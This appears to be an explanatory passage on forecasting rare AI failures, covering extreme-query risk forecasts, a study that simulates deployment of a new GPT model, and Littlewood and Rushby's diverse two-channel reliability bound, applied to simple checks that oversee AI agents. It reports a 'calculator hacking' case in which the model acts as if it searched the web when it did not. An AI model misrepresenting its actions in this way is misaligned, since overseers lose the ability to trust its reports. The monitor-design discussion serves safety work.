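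### How well have forecasts worked?

Jones and colleagues used the ten riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful answer. They found that the logarithm of this probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the probability is 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

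Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The test queries came from the same distribution as the later ones. The forecasts could be much worse if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

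OpenAI has checked its predictions of how often a new model will misbehave against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and later in the new model's real conversations. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

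The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, or 21 times as many. They think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the real system. Overall, their predictions were not significantly more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

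An estimate accurate to within a factor of five is useful for failures that occur a few times in 100,000 replies. For catastrophes, it is hard to observe any cases at all. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

### A simple check that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes support a low failure rate by reasoning about a system's design instead of testing it millions of times. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed such an argument from work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have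 no design faults.

For two complex systems, the chance of a joint failure depends on the covariance between their difficulties, which engineers usually cannot measure. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple system has any fault that could ever make it fail.

Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the chance that the simple one contains such a fault. If the simple system is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If it is flawed, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple system contains a fault does not vary from one emergency to the next, so once p_A and p_B are known, learning that it is flawed says nothing about whether the complex one will fail this time. Therefore

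P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a mistake in the safety requirements could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance C for such common causes. With C at one in 100,000, p_A at one in a thousand and p_B at one in a hundred, the bound is

C + p_A × p_B = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or about one failure in 50,000 emergencies. Two complex systems that each fail once in a thousand might do better than this, but without knowing the covariance, engineers could not justify the claim. The allowance for common causes also sets a floor. If p_A and p_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

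The estimate of p_B is based on the simplicity of the design, mathematical proofs and testing. A single failure in testing disproves perfection. The 1% is a degree of belief, not a failure rate, so if the simple system does have a fault, it may fail every time it is needed.

The same argument could apply to an AI agent. A group of models might vote on each command, while a short program blocks any command that would delete a storage volume marked as live. The models are far too complex for anyone to call them perfect, but an engineer might be able to prove the program correct. If someone forgets to mark a live volume, however, the models and the program may both allow its deletion, so C has to cover that mistake.

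The simple check must also be able to act alone. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its alarm only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers did this to avoid false alarms. An operator who gives a simple safety check just one vote alongside several models makes the same mistake.

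False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had mistaken the aircraft's real, rapid rolling for faulty data and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count the harm from false alarms alongside the harm from missed failures. A false alarm usually does little harm if the check only pauses an agent for human review, but it could cause data loss if the check stops the agent halfway through moving a database.
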